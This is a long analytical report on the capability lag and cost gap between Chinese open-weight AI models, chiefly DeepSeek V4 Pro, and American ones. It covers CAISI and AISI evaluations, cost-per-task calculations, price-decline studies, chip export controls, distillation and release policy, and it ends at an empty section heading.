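CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results. That rules out dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but the original choice could still be biased, since CAISI had known since 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software and cyber. The report also doesn't link to a dated record of the commitment, and its chart comparing CAISI's results with DeepSeek's shows only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails.

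Other parts of the design count in CAISI's favour. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores and reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests, which a hostile evaluator would have had little reason to publish. AISI offers a partial check from outside the United States, though it works with CAISI and is part of an allied government. An evaluator with no stake in the American or Chinese AI industry would be more convincing, especially if it could examine the private tests.

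### One model's lag under different choices

V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026. Its lag depends on which tests count and which earlier models it matches:

| Choice | Closest models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI reads them | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 1.6–2.6 |
| CAISI's public benchmarks without cyber | Opus 4.6 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on reasoning | 3–6 |
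| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI's long network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| All of CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5 | 8.5 |
| All of CAISI's benchmarks, plus a month for longer American safety testing | GPT-5 | 9.5 |

CAISI gives the lag as "about 8" months, and counting from the exact release dates gives 8.5. The last row adds scaling01's guess and is the most speculative.

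A company that wants help with science questions or routine programming could reasonably use the estimate of 2.6 months. That figure is too low for general capability because it leaves out the areas where V4 Pro is weakest. Five to eight months is more credible, and the upper end depends on how much one trusts CAISI's private tests. A reader who rejects CAISI's results entirely can still use DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months.

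## Comparing the cost of the same work

A model with a low list price can still be expensive to use if it generates more tokens than a rival or fails more often. Converting list prices into the cost of finished work takes a few steps, and any of them can change which model is cheaper.

### From list price to completed tasks

Developers usually charge separate rates for fresh input, cached input and output. Fresh input is text the model reads for the first time. Cached input is text it rereads at later steps of a job, and developers charge less for it because they can reuse stored calculations. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

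The cost of one attempt at a task is:

cost per attempt = fresh input × fresh price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

If a model makes one attempt at each task in a set, then:

cost per completed task = average cost per attempt / success rate

The average includes failed attempts, because the buyer pays for those too.

CAISI used these list prices in its May 2026 comparison:

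| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges 120 times less for cached input than for fresh input, and OpenAI charges 10 times less. The share of input that comes from the cache can therefore decide which model is cheaper, as two jobs with invented token counts show:

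| Invented job | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many new documents | 100,000 | 900,000 | 20,000 | $0.26 | $0.23 |
| Long agent session | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | $0.13 | $0.26 |

V4 Pro costs slightly more than GPT-5.4 mini on the first job because fresh input makes up two thirds of its cost. On the second job, it costs half as much. The two models would cost the same on the first job if the number of cached tokens rose to about 1.3 million.

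The table assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which they rarely do. If V4 Pro generated 60,000 tokens in the long session while GPT-5.4 mini still generated 20,000, V4 Pro would cost $0.27 and no longer be cheaper.

Success rates can also change which model is cheaper. Suppose V4 Pro completed 60% of jobs like the first one and GPT-5.4 mini completed 45%. Each attempt with GPT-5.4 mini would still be cheaper, but each completed task would cost $0.52, compared with $0.43 for V4 Pro. The two models had almost the same success rates in CAISI's hacking and software tests, so adjusting for success rates matters more for models whose rates differ more.

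The formula leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. Software often comes with automatic tests, but a person has to read a legal memo, and when checking is this expensive, token prices hardly affect the total. If checking costs $5 per attempt, a model that costs $0.13 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time comes to $8.55 per completed task, while one that costs $0.26 and succeeds 70% of the time comes to $7.51.

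### The published comparisons

CAISI and AISI have both compared the costs of Chinese and American models, with very different results:

| Evaluator | Chinese model | American model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Sep 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5-mini | American model 35% cheaper on average over 13 benchmarks |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Chinese model between 53% cheaper and 41% dearer over 7 benchmarks |
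| AISI, Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 against $12.50 per hacking task |
| AISI, Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 against $15.17 per hacking task |

In September 2025, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Seven months later, it found that DeepSeek's cost less on most tests. DeepSeek and its American competitor had both released new models in between, and CAISI had changed its benchmarks, so the two results don't show how the cost of any one product changed.

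Within the 2026 comparison, V4 Pro's relative cost varied by a factor of three between benchmarks, even though the models and price lists stayed the same. The count of five wins in seven also depends on which benchmarks CAISI could include. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method doesn't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of the technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. Of the remaining seven, three test mathematics and two test science. Only the hacking and software benchmarks involve long sessions with tools, where cached input matters most.

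AISI also priced its simulated network attack. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are both Chinese, yet GLM-5.2 cost about 39 times as much as V4 Pro, while Opus cost less than twice as much as GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 is more expensive than other open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A single figure for how much cheaper Chinese models are would hide most of this variation.

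V4 Pro's $1.19 depends heavily on DeepSeek's cache discount. At the prices CAISI used, 100 million tokens would cost at least $1.45 even if all of them were cached. DeepSeek had therefore probably cut its prices by the time AISI made its estimate, and nearly all the tokens must have been cached. If DeepSeek discounted cached input by 90%, as OpenAI does, the same run would cost at least $17 at the prices CAISI used.

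AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bills may have been different. An organisation that won't send its data to DeepSeek's own service can't assume it will get DeepSeek's cache discount elsewhere.

### The choice of reference model

V4 Pro cost about 45 times less than Opus 4.5 in AISI's comparison. In CAISI's comparison, it cost from about half to 1.4 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini. The tasks differed, but the choice of American model probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

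CAISI started with American models and removed any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This comparison helps a buyer looking for the cheapest American substitute, but it makes DeepSeek's cost advantage look smaller than a comparison with a typical American model would. The filter's weakness is that CAISI removes models with a high price per token before measuring their cost per task, which can be low if they use few tokens.

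AISI compared each open-weight model with the frontier model whose hacking ability it had matched. This comparison shows how much cheaper a given level of attack has become since a frontier model first reached it, which is useful for judging the threat. But it exaggerates how much a buyer would save by choosing an open-weight model, because Opus 4.5 was already several months old and its buyers were also paying for abilities other than hacking. GPT-5.4 mini and V4 Pro scored the same on CAISI's hacking benchmark, so a buyer who wanted that level of skill from a closed model may not have needed Opus.

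A long attack would still cost more with GPT-5.4 mini than with V4 Pro. At the list price CAISI recorded, 100 million tokens would cost at least $7.50, about six times AISI's figure for V4 Pro. AISI published no result for GPT-5.4 mini on the range, so it is unclear how far an attacker would get for that money.

### Counting only the tasks that both models solve

CAISI averaged costs over the tasks that both models solved. AISI counted only tasks that both models solved on every attempt. Such rules are useful because a stronger model also solves harder tasks, which take more tokens, so averaging over everything each model solved would overstate the stronger model's cost for the same work.

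But the rule drops the cost of failure, and a failed attempt can be the most expensive kind if the model keeps trying until it reaches its token limit. It also drops the tasks that only one of the models can do. An invented set of 100 tasks shows how much this can matter:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks that both solve | $0.10 each | $0.30 each |
| 40 tasks that only the stronger model solves | $0.50 each, failed | $0.60 each |
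| 20 tasks that neither solves | $0.50 each, failed | $1.00 each, failed |
| Total spending | $34 | $56 |
| Cost per completed task | $0.85 | $0.70 |

The weaker model is three times cheaper on the tasks that both solve, yet it costs more per completed task.

CAISI's rule probably distorts the comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini very little, because their success rates are close. AISI's rule is more of a problem because it limits the comparison to tasks that are easy for both models. Its two pairs of models also have different sets of shared tasks, so GLM-5.2's $6.12 and V4 Pro's $0.28 can't be compared directly. The cost of a network attack is flawed for a different reason. Every run gets the same number of tokens however far the model progresses, and V4 Pro, the cheapest model, also made less progress than the others. Neither institute has published a cost per completed task that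 includes failed attempts.

### Prices and underlying costs

Buyers care about the price, but whether a low price can last depends on what the provider spends on chips, electricity and staff to run the model, and on who pays for training the next one.

An American developer's price includes a margin. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic expected a gross margin of 40% in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which means about 60 cents of every dollar would go to the direct costs of running the models. If that average margin applied to Opus 4.5, the $12.50 hacking task would have cost $7.50 without it. That is still 27 times what V4 Pro cost at DeepSeek's list price, so Anthropic's margin explains little of the difference.

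Chinese developers' low prices are often attributed to subsidies. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a joint investigation with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The developers are indeed losing money, and two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), now publish accounts, having listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

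| Developer | Revenue in 2025 | Loss in 2025 | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (projected) | $4.5 billion | $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation | $1.2 |
| MiniMax | $79 million | $250 million, adjusted | $3.2 |
| Z.ai | $105 million | $680 million | $6.5 |

The Chinese figures come from Fortune (2026). The three companies report their losses on different accounting bases, so the last column is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that, relative to their size, MiniMax and Z.ai depended more on outside money than Anthropic did. Investors were willing to provide it. South China Morning Post's *What Zhipu and MiniMax’s first post-IPO earnings say about the 2 Chinese* (2026) reports that they kept bidding up both companies' shares despite the widening losses.

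A developer can lose money overall while charging more for each token than it costs to produce. MiniMax seems to be in this position. According to China Innovation Watch, its sales of API access and other services to businesses had a gross margin of 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. Its overall margin was 23.3%, so the rest of its business must have been much less profitable. Research and development cost $180 million over the same period, more than three times revenue. Z.ai's research spending in 2024 was seven times its revenue.

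MiniMax reported a net loss of $512 million for those nine months, twice its adjusted loss for the whole year. Much of the net loss must therefore come from items that the company excludes from its adjusted results, and these may have little to do with what it charges for tokens.

These accounts count against the claim that MiniMax sells API access below its running costs, but they can't rule out state support, because cheap computing power from a local government would lower the developer's recorded costs and raise its margin. The accounts also don't cover Moonshot or DeepSeek, which has the lowest prices in these comparisons.

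### Other hosts and private servers

Because V4 Pro's weights are open, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, but must cover its own costs. Comparing these companies' prices with DeepSeek's provides evidence that no developer's accounts can. If hosts outside China charge about the same as DeepSeek and make a profit, DeepSeek's price covers the cost of running the model. If they all have to charge several times more, DeepSeek may be subsidized, or it may just have better software and busier servers.

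Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expect competition between hosts to keep the price of open-weight models close to the cost of the chips they run on. A host doesn't have to recover the cost of training, whereas a closed developer has to fund its research from its margin or from investors. Open-weight models can therefore be cheaper even if they are no more efficient to run. Someone still has to pay for their training, and developers may find this harder if they release the models for free. The House committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

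List prices can also differ from what customers pay. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) points to discounts for large commitments, work that can wait, and companies with their own contracts, most of which are secret. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at release: a discounted launch price from the developer, the regular price recorded by a comparison site, and resellers' prices. A comparison based on list prices will overstate the price advantage of Chinese models if American developers give their large customers bigger discounts than Chinese developers do.

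A company that runs a model on its own or rented servers pays for time instead of tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the servers / millions of tokens processed per hour

Suppose a company's servers cost $30 an hour and can process 20 million tokens an hour. At full use, a million tokens cost $1.50. If the company has enough work to use only a tenth of that capacity, a million tokens cost $15. A small user will therefore usually pay less through a shared service, while self-hosting suits a company that has steady, heavy demand or has to keep its data private. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on rented chips but used DeepSeek's list prices in the cost comparison, so its result doesn't show what self-hosting costs.

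### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Estimates of how quickly a given level of ability becomes cheaper range from less than twofold a year to several hundredfold:

| Study | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Tokens from the cheapest model above a benchmark score | Nov 2021–Feb 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full run of a benchmark at a fixed score | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
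| Epoch AI, per task | The cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Zhu | Tokens at a fixed capability, across the market | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | 1.7 times (40%) |

For its per-token estimates, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched or beat a well-known model's score. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. A price trend line fitted through the models in between falls 40-fold a year.

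The 900-fold rate has a much weaker basis. It matches the price trend for GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark, which is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in that time, a factor of about 60, and projecting that pace over a full year gives the 900-fold figure. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest price declines will persist.

A price per token misses changes in how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token counts by the lowest available prices to find what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They then fitted this equation:

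log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The main analysis kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mathematics test OTIS-AIME.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower fall than Epoch AI did. Newer models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens, which offsets part of the lower price. Their data begin in April 2024, after the first rush of price cuts. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason matters most for comparing the cost of the same work, because that cost depends on the number of tokens used as well as the price per token.

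Token use can also fall. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI, so the price per token must have roughly tripled. A study that compared only token prices would have recorded an increase even though the same work had become much cheaper.

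How fast the cost falls also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of their benchmarks to paid work, they estimated that the cost fell 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% confidence interval runs from a rise of almost 50% a year to a 32-fold fall. The estimate is based on 13 data points, and the researchers applied current cache prices to past months because no historical record of those prices existed.

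Open-weight models help to separate the effect of better technology on cost from that of thinner margins, because they leave little room for margin. Among these models, the cost of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing that by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves roughly a threefold yearly gain from better models and software. The result is similar with the newer hardware figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023.

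Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record took a larger model or longer reasoning. A buyer who always wants the best model may therefore pay more every year, though one who needs only last year's ability pays much less.

### Zhu's price index

Zhu asks how prices changed across the whole market, as a statistical agency would for computers or cars. The data combine 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 4,605 benchmark results. The index comes from this equation:

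log(price) = α + β × capability + δₜ

β shows how much more a more capable model costs, and δₜ is the general level of prices in month t once capability is held fixed. From January 2025 to July 2026, that level fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The list prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year.

Almost all of the decline thus came from new models that were more capable at a similar price. Developers seldom cut the price of an old model, so an old closed model will usually look expensive next to a new open one, even if its developer now sells the same capability for less in a newer model. This is another reason to be careful with AISI's comparisons.

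The decline came in steps, and developers in both countries contributed. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the fall in February 2025, the second-largest monthly drop. OpenAI's smallest models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, were the biggest contributors in the other two months with large drops. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, though the data are too noisy to rule out a modest change in either direction.

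The 40% figure depends on the capability scores. Zhu found signs of contamination in six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those benchmarks left the models in almost exactly the same order but changed the distances between them. The annual fall ranges from 29% to 59% across the treatments.

Zhu's index falls more slowly than the other estimates partly because it covers every listed model, not just the cheapest. But even the lowest price per token among models in the upper part of the January 2025 capability range fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the cutoff, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. The index also covers a later period and doesn't adjust for token use, which probably explains much of the remaining difference.

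An August 2026 version of the paper also gave a result for the price per completed task, which Zhu withdrew in November. The token counts came from a single measurement that summer, so the data couldn't show whether models had needed more or fewer tokens earlier. The revised paper finds no clear rise or fall in the price per task. This doesn't contradict the 13-fold annual fall that Epoch AI reported in September, because Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that estimate depends on.

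### How long a price advantage lasts

Suppose a Chinese model costs r times less than an American model of the same ability, and the American price of that ability falls by a factor of k each year. American developers will reach today's Chinese price after:

months = 12 × log(r) / log(k)

The result depends heavily on which rate of decline one believes:

| Starting advantage | 13-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
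|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (V4 Pro's best result against GPT-5.4 mini) | 4 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2.5 times (GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.6) | 4 months | 7 months | 21 months |
| 45 times (V4 Pro against Opus 4.5) | 18 months | 28 months | 89 months |

The faster rates are more relevant to buyers who switch to whichever model does a task most cheaply, because those rates follow the cheapest option and account for the number of tokens used. Zhu's rate applies to buyers who choose a typical model at each level of ability. The index was flat in early 2026, so the faster rates, which are averages over longer periods, may not hold in any given half-year.

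The formula also treats the Chinese price as fixed. If Chinese developers cut their prices just as quickly, American developers will keep reaching old Chinese prices without closing the gap. Gundlach and colleagues' data give only weak evidence on this. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell at nearly the same rate for open-weight models (4.6-fold a year) as for all models (5.3-fold). On OTIS-AIME, they fell 4.7-fold a year for open-weight models and 11.7-fold for all models, which would suggest that costs fell faster for closed models, but the confidence intervals overlap.

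A modest cost advantage, such as the 35% saving CAISI found for an American model in 2025, can disappear with a single model release or price change. DeepSeek's cost advantage on long jobs that rely heavily on cached input is larger and may last longer, but it depends on a discount that DeepSeek can withdraw and rivals can copy.

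## What widens and narrows the lag

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. American developers have far more computing power, which should put them further ahead than that, but Chinese developers close part of the gap by learning from American models and methods. Decisions about which models to release also affect how much of the gap outsiders can measure.

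### Computing power

Developers need AI chips to test new methods, train models and serve customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

The think tank IFP has converted the national difference into months. As ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the estimate, leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same:

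expected lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

The ratio of American to Chinese computing power is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions make computing power 60% more expensive for them. These figures imply a ratio of 6.4 and a lag of 8.7 months. Both lag estimates are longer than the measured average, so Chinese developers probably have some other source of progress.

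Export controls work by keeping the ratio high, but Chinese companies still use American chips. They buy some legally, smuggle some and rent the largest share, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that covers AI risks. It expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Renting grew after October 2023, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for any entity based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power, which data centres in Southeast Asia then supplied to Chinese companies.

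BIS moved to close the remote-access loophole on 19 November 2026. Chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world now need a licence if the centre gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together, and that chips already installed can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such a company. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation involved, 750 H100s running at a typical 40% efficiency would take about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a January 2025 model much smaller than current flagships.

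### Reported delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

The evidence on the rule's effects comes mainly from unnamed sources in a late-November Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and one source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule was only a week old, so it can hardly have caused the initial delay, which the same source blamed partly on American safeguards against distillation. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

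Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and a source thought Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027. A developer's average lag includes half the time between its releases, so a change from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. China's lag would grow by less if another Chinese developer released a better model in the meantime.

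Some Chinese developers are less exposed than others to US curbs on overseas computing. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been building systems with Huawei. Huawei's chips are not yet an equal substitute. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on them. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

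### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs lets a follower acquire abilities that the leader paid to develop. This has become more valuable as leaders spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because the follower can skip some of that process. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites an estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026.

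American developers say that Chinese rivals covertly extract capabilities from their models at scale. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges and also named Alibaba and Z.ai. The House Homeland Security Committee found in November that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data.

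Anthropic benefits commercially from tougher action against these companies, but other evidence supports the basic claim. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. Such documents show that the practice is common, but they can't show how much a particular flagship model gained from it.

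Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no commitments.

The specific accusation against K3 is hard to judge. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained it on outputs from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so its outputs could have influenced only the last stage of training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a distiller would collect few such answers. But Chinese models had been weakest in hacking and software for at least a year, which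 could also explain the results. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits a month later, so a Chinese developer could evidently build that skill despite the filters.

### How many months distillation saves

IFP estimates that China's chip shortage should put it 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. By the formula above, that is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates, in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the view that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold.

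If IFP's figures are right, the formula gives these long-run lags:

| Situation | Effective ratio of computing power | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation continues | 4 | 6.5 |
| Chinese developers lose half their computing power | 8 | 9.8 |
| Distillation ends | 16 | 13 |
| Both | 32 | 16.3 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI reads the same experiments as showing that the savings from distillation depend heavily on the test. Distillation cut the computing power needed by several times on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, but by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics benchmark. The estimate also leaves no room for any gains Chinese developers made by copying methods, because 13 months minus 6.5 already equals the lag that most evaluators measure.

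A practitioner at the AI developer Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that the effect of distillation is oversold. In this view, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. This requires varied practice tasks and reliable ways to mark them, which are hard to build and can't be obtained from a rival's outputs. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without distilled examples, though less efficiently.

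That shows Chinese developers could manage without distillation, but not that they could progress as fast. ByteDance is the closest test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 to stop distilling other companies' models and acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly allow ByteDance to overtake. Distillation therefore seems likely to save several months, but the figure of 6.5 months is a rough guess.

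The safeguards introduced in 2026 may provide better evidence. Anthropic says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects people to find ways around them. The safeguards may cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. Reuters' source said that Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta instead, so restrictions by two companies may only lead distillers to use other companies' models.

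### Methods that spread, and research that stays inside

Followers also learn from published papers, from researchers who change jobs, and from seeing that an approach works. After OpenAI released o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training computation. Chinese companies learn from each other too. Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee that Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

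Epoch AI doubts that copied methods close much of a tenfold gap in computing power. American developers can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Z.ai can. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also use more computing power on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they can't answer most of their research questions by copying. ChinaTalk gives more weight to falling prices. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks, which followers can often buy for much less a few months later.

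Leaders can slow this spread by publishing less and withholding their best models. ChinaTalk's personal estimate adds two months to America's lead to account for unreleased models. A company can also use an unreleased model to help build its successor before rivals can learn from it. In April 2026 Epoch AI considered the gains from this perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Companies with more chips can run more copies of better models, so the capability gap could widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Chinese developers also say their models speed up their research, which would offset part of this effect.

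### Release policy

A change in release policy can move the measured lag even if no model becomes more or less capable. Suppose American developers start holding each new model for three extra months of safety testing. The score gap starts to shrink at once, because Chinese models keep improving while the best released American score stays the same. The look-back lag doesn't change until Chinese models reach the score of the first delayed model. If the lag was seven months, it then falls to four. ChinaTalk argues that such delays would also give Chinese developers fewer new models to learn from, so their progress would slow and the true gap might hold steady or widen.

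Governments can impose a change like this overnight. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* recounts that on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using it and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 the next day. GLM-5.2 trailed Fable 5 by nine points on the Artificial Analysis index, but customers could not use Fable 5 at the time.

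Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only as a closed service. If such a model became China's best, the country's open-weight lag would grow but its national lag would not. That had not happened by late November, when the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the top Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, foreign evaluators could test only older models, and the national lag would also appear to grow.

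Licences matter less, because anyone can still download the weights even where large commercial users must negotiate separate terms. They change the lag only for an evaluator that counts only models with unrestricted licences. Companies also reverse their release policies. Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success, while Meta has moved towards closed releases.

### The reports of widening in November 2026

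Tom's Hardware reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September. It gives no source for the nine-month figure. The earlier range came from Mozilla, whose best estimate was 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The supporting evidence is also weak. The article cites an 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The gap was half that in June, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. The article also presents Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a general gap, although it covers only hacking. Raschka put K3.1 Pro just 93 days behind.

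The new chip rule can't have caused a widening of several months. A look-back lag grows by at most one day per day, so a rule that took effect on 19 November could have added no more than 11 days by the end of the month. Safeguards against distillation had been in place longer, so they are a more plausible cause of any change that had already happened. The House committee warned of the opposite trend in hacking, saying the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held.

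The lag is more likely to widen in 2027. Chan told VOA that he expects it to widen in the near term, as limits on rented chips begin to affect the large training runs behind flagship models. He also thinks the move to domestic hardware could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

### Causes that can change quickly

| Cause | Who can change it | When the lag would probably respond |
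|---|---|---|
| Access to American models' outputs | American developers | Within months, in updates to existing models |
| Access to rented American chips | The US and host governments | With the next flagship models |
| Release dates and openness | Developers and both governments | From the next release |
| Chinese chip production | Chinese chipmakers, with state support | Over years |
| Spread of methods | Nobody directly | Gradually |

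The first three could break a trend, and governments have already acted quickly on chips. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Policy can also loosen quickly. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but the Chinese government told companies to hold off.

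The November rule might not last in its present form. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered rentals. Some operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will decide case by case. If it approves most applications, Moonshot could keep much of the capacity it planned to use for Kimi K4.

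## Whether the lag can be forecast

The best simple forecast is that China's lag will stay the same. On Epoch AI's scores, that forecast would have been off by 1.8 months on average when made six months ahead, and extending a trend would have done worse. The record is too short to judge longer-range forecasts with much confidence, and the cost gap is even harder to forecast.

### What a stable lag means

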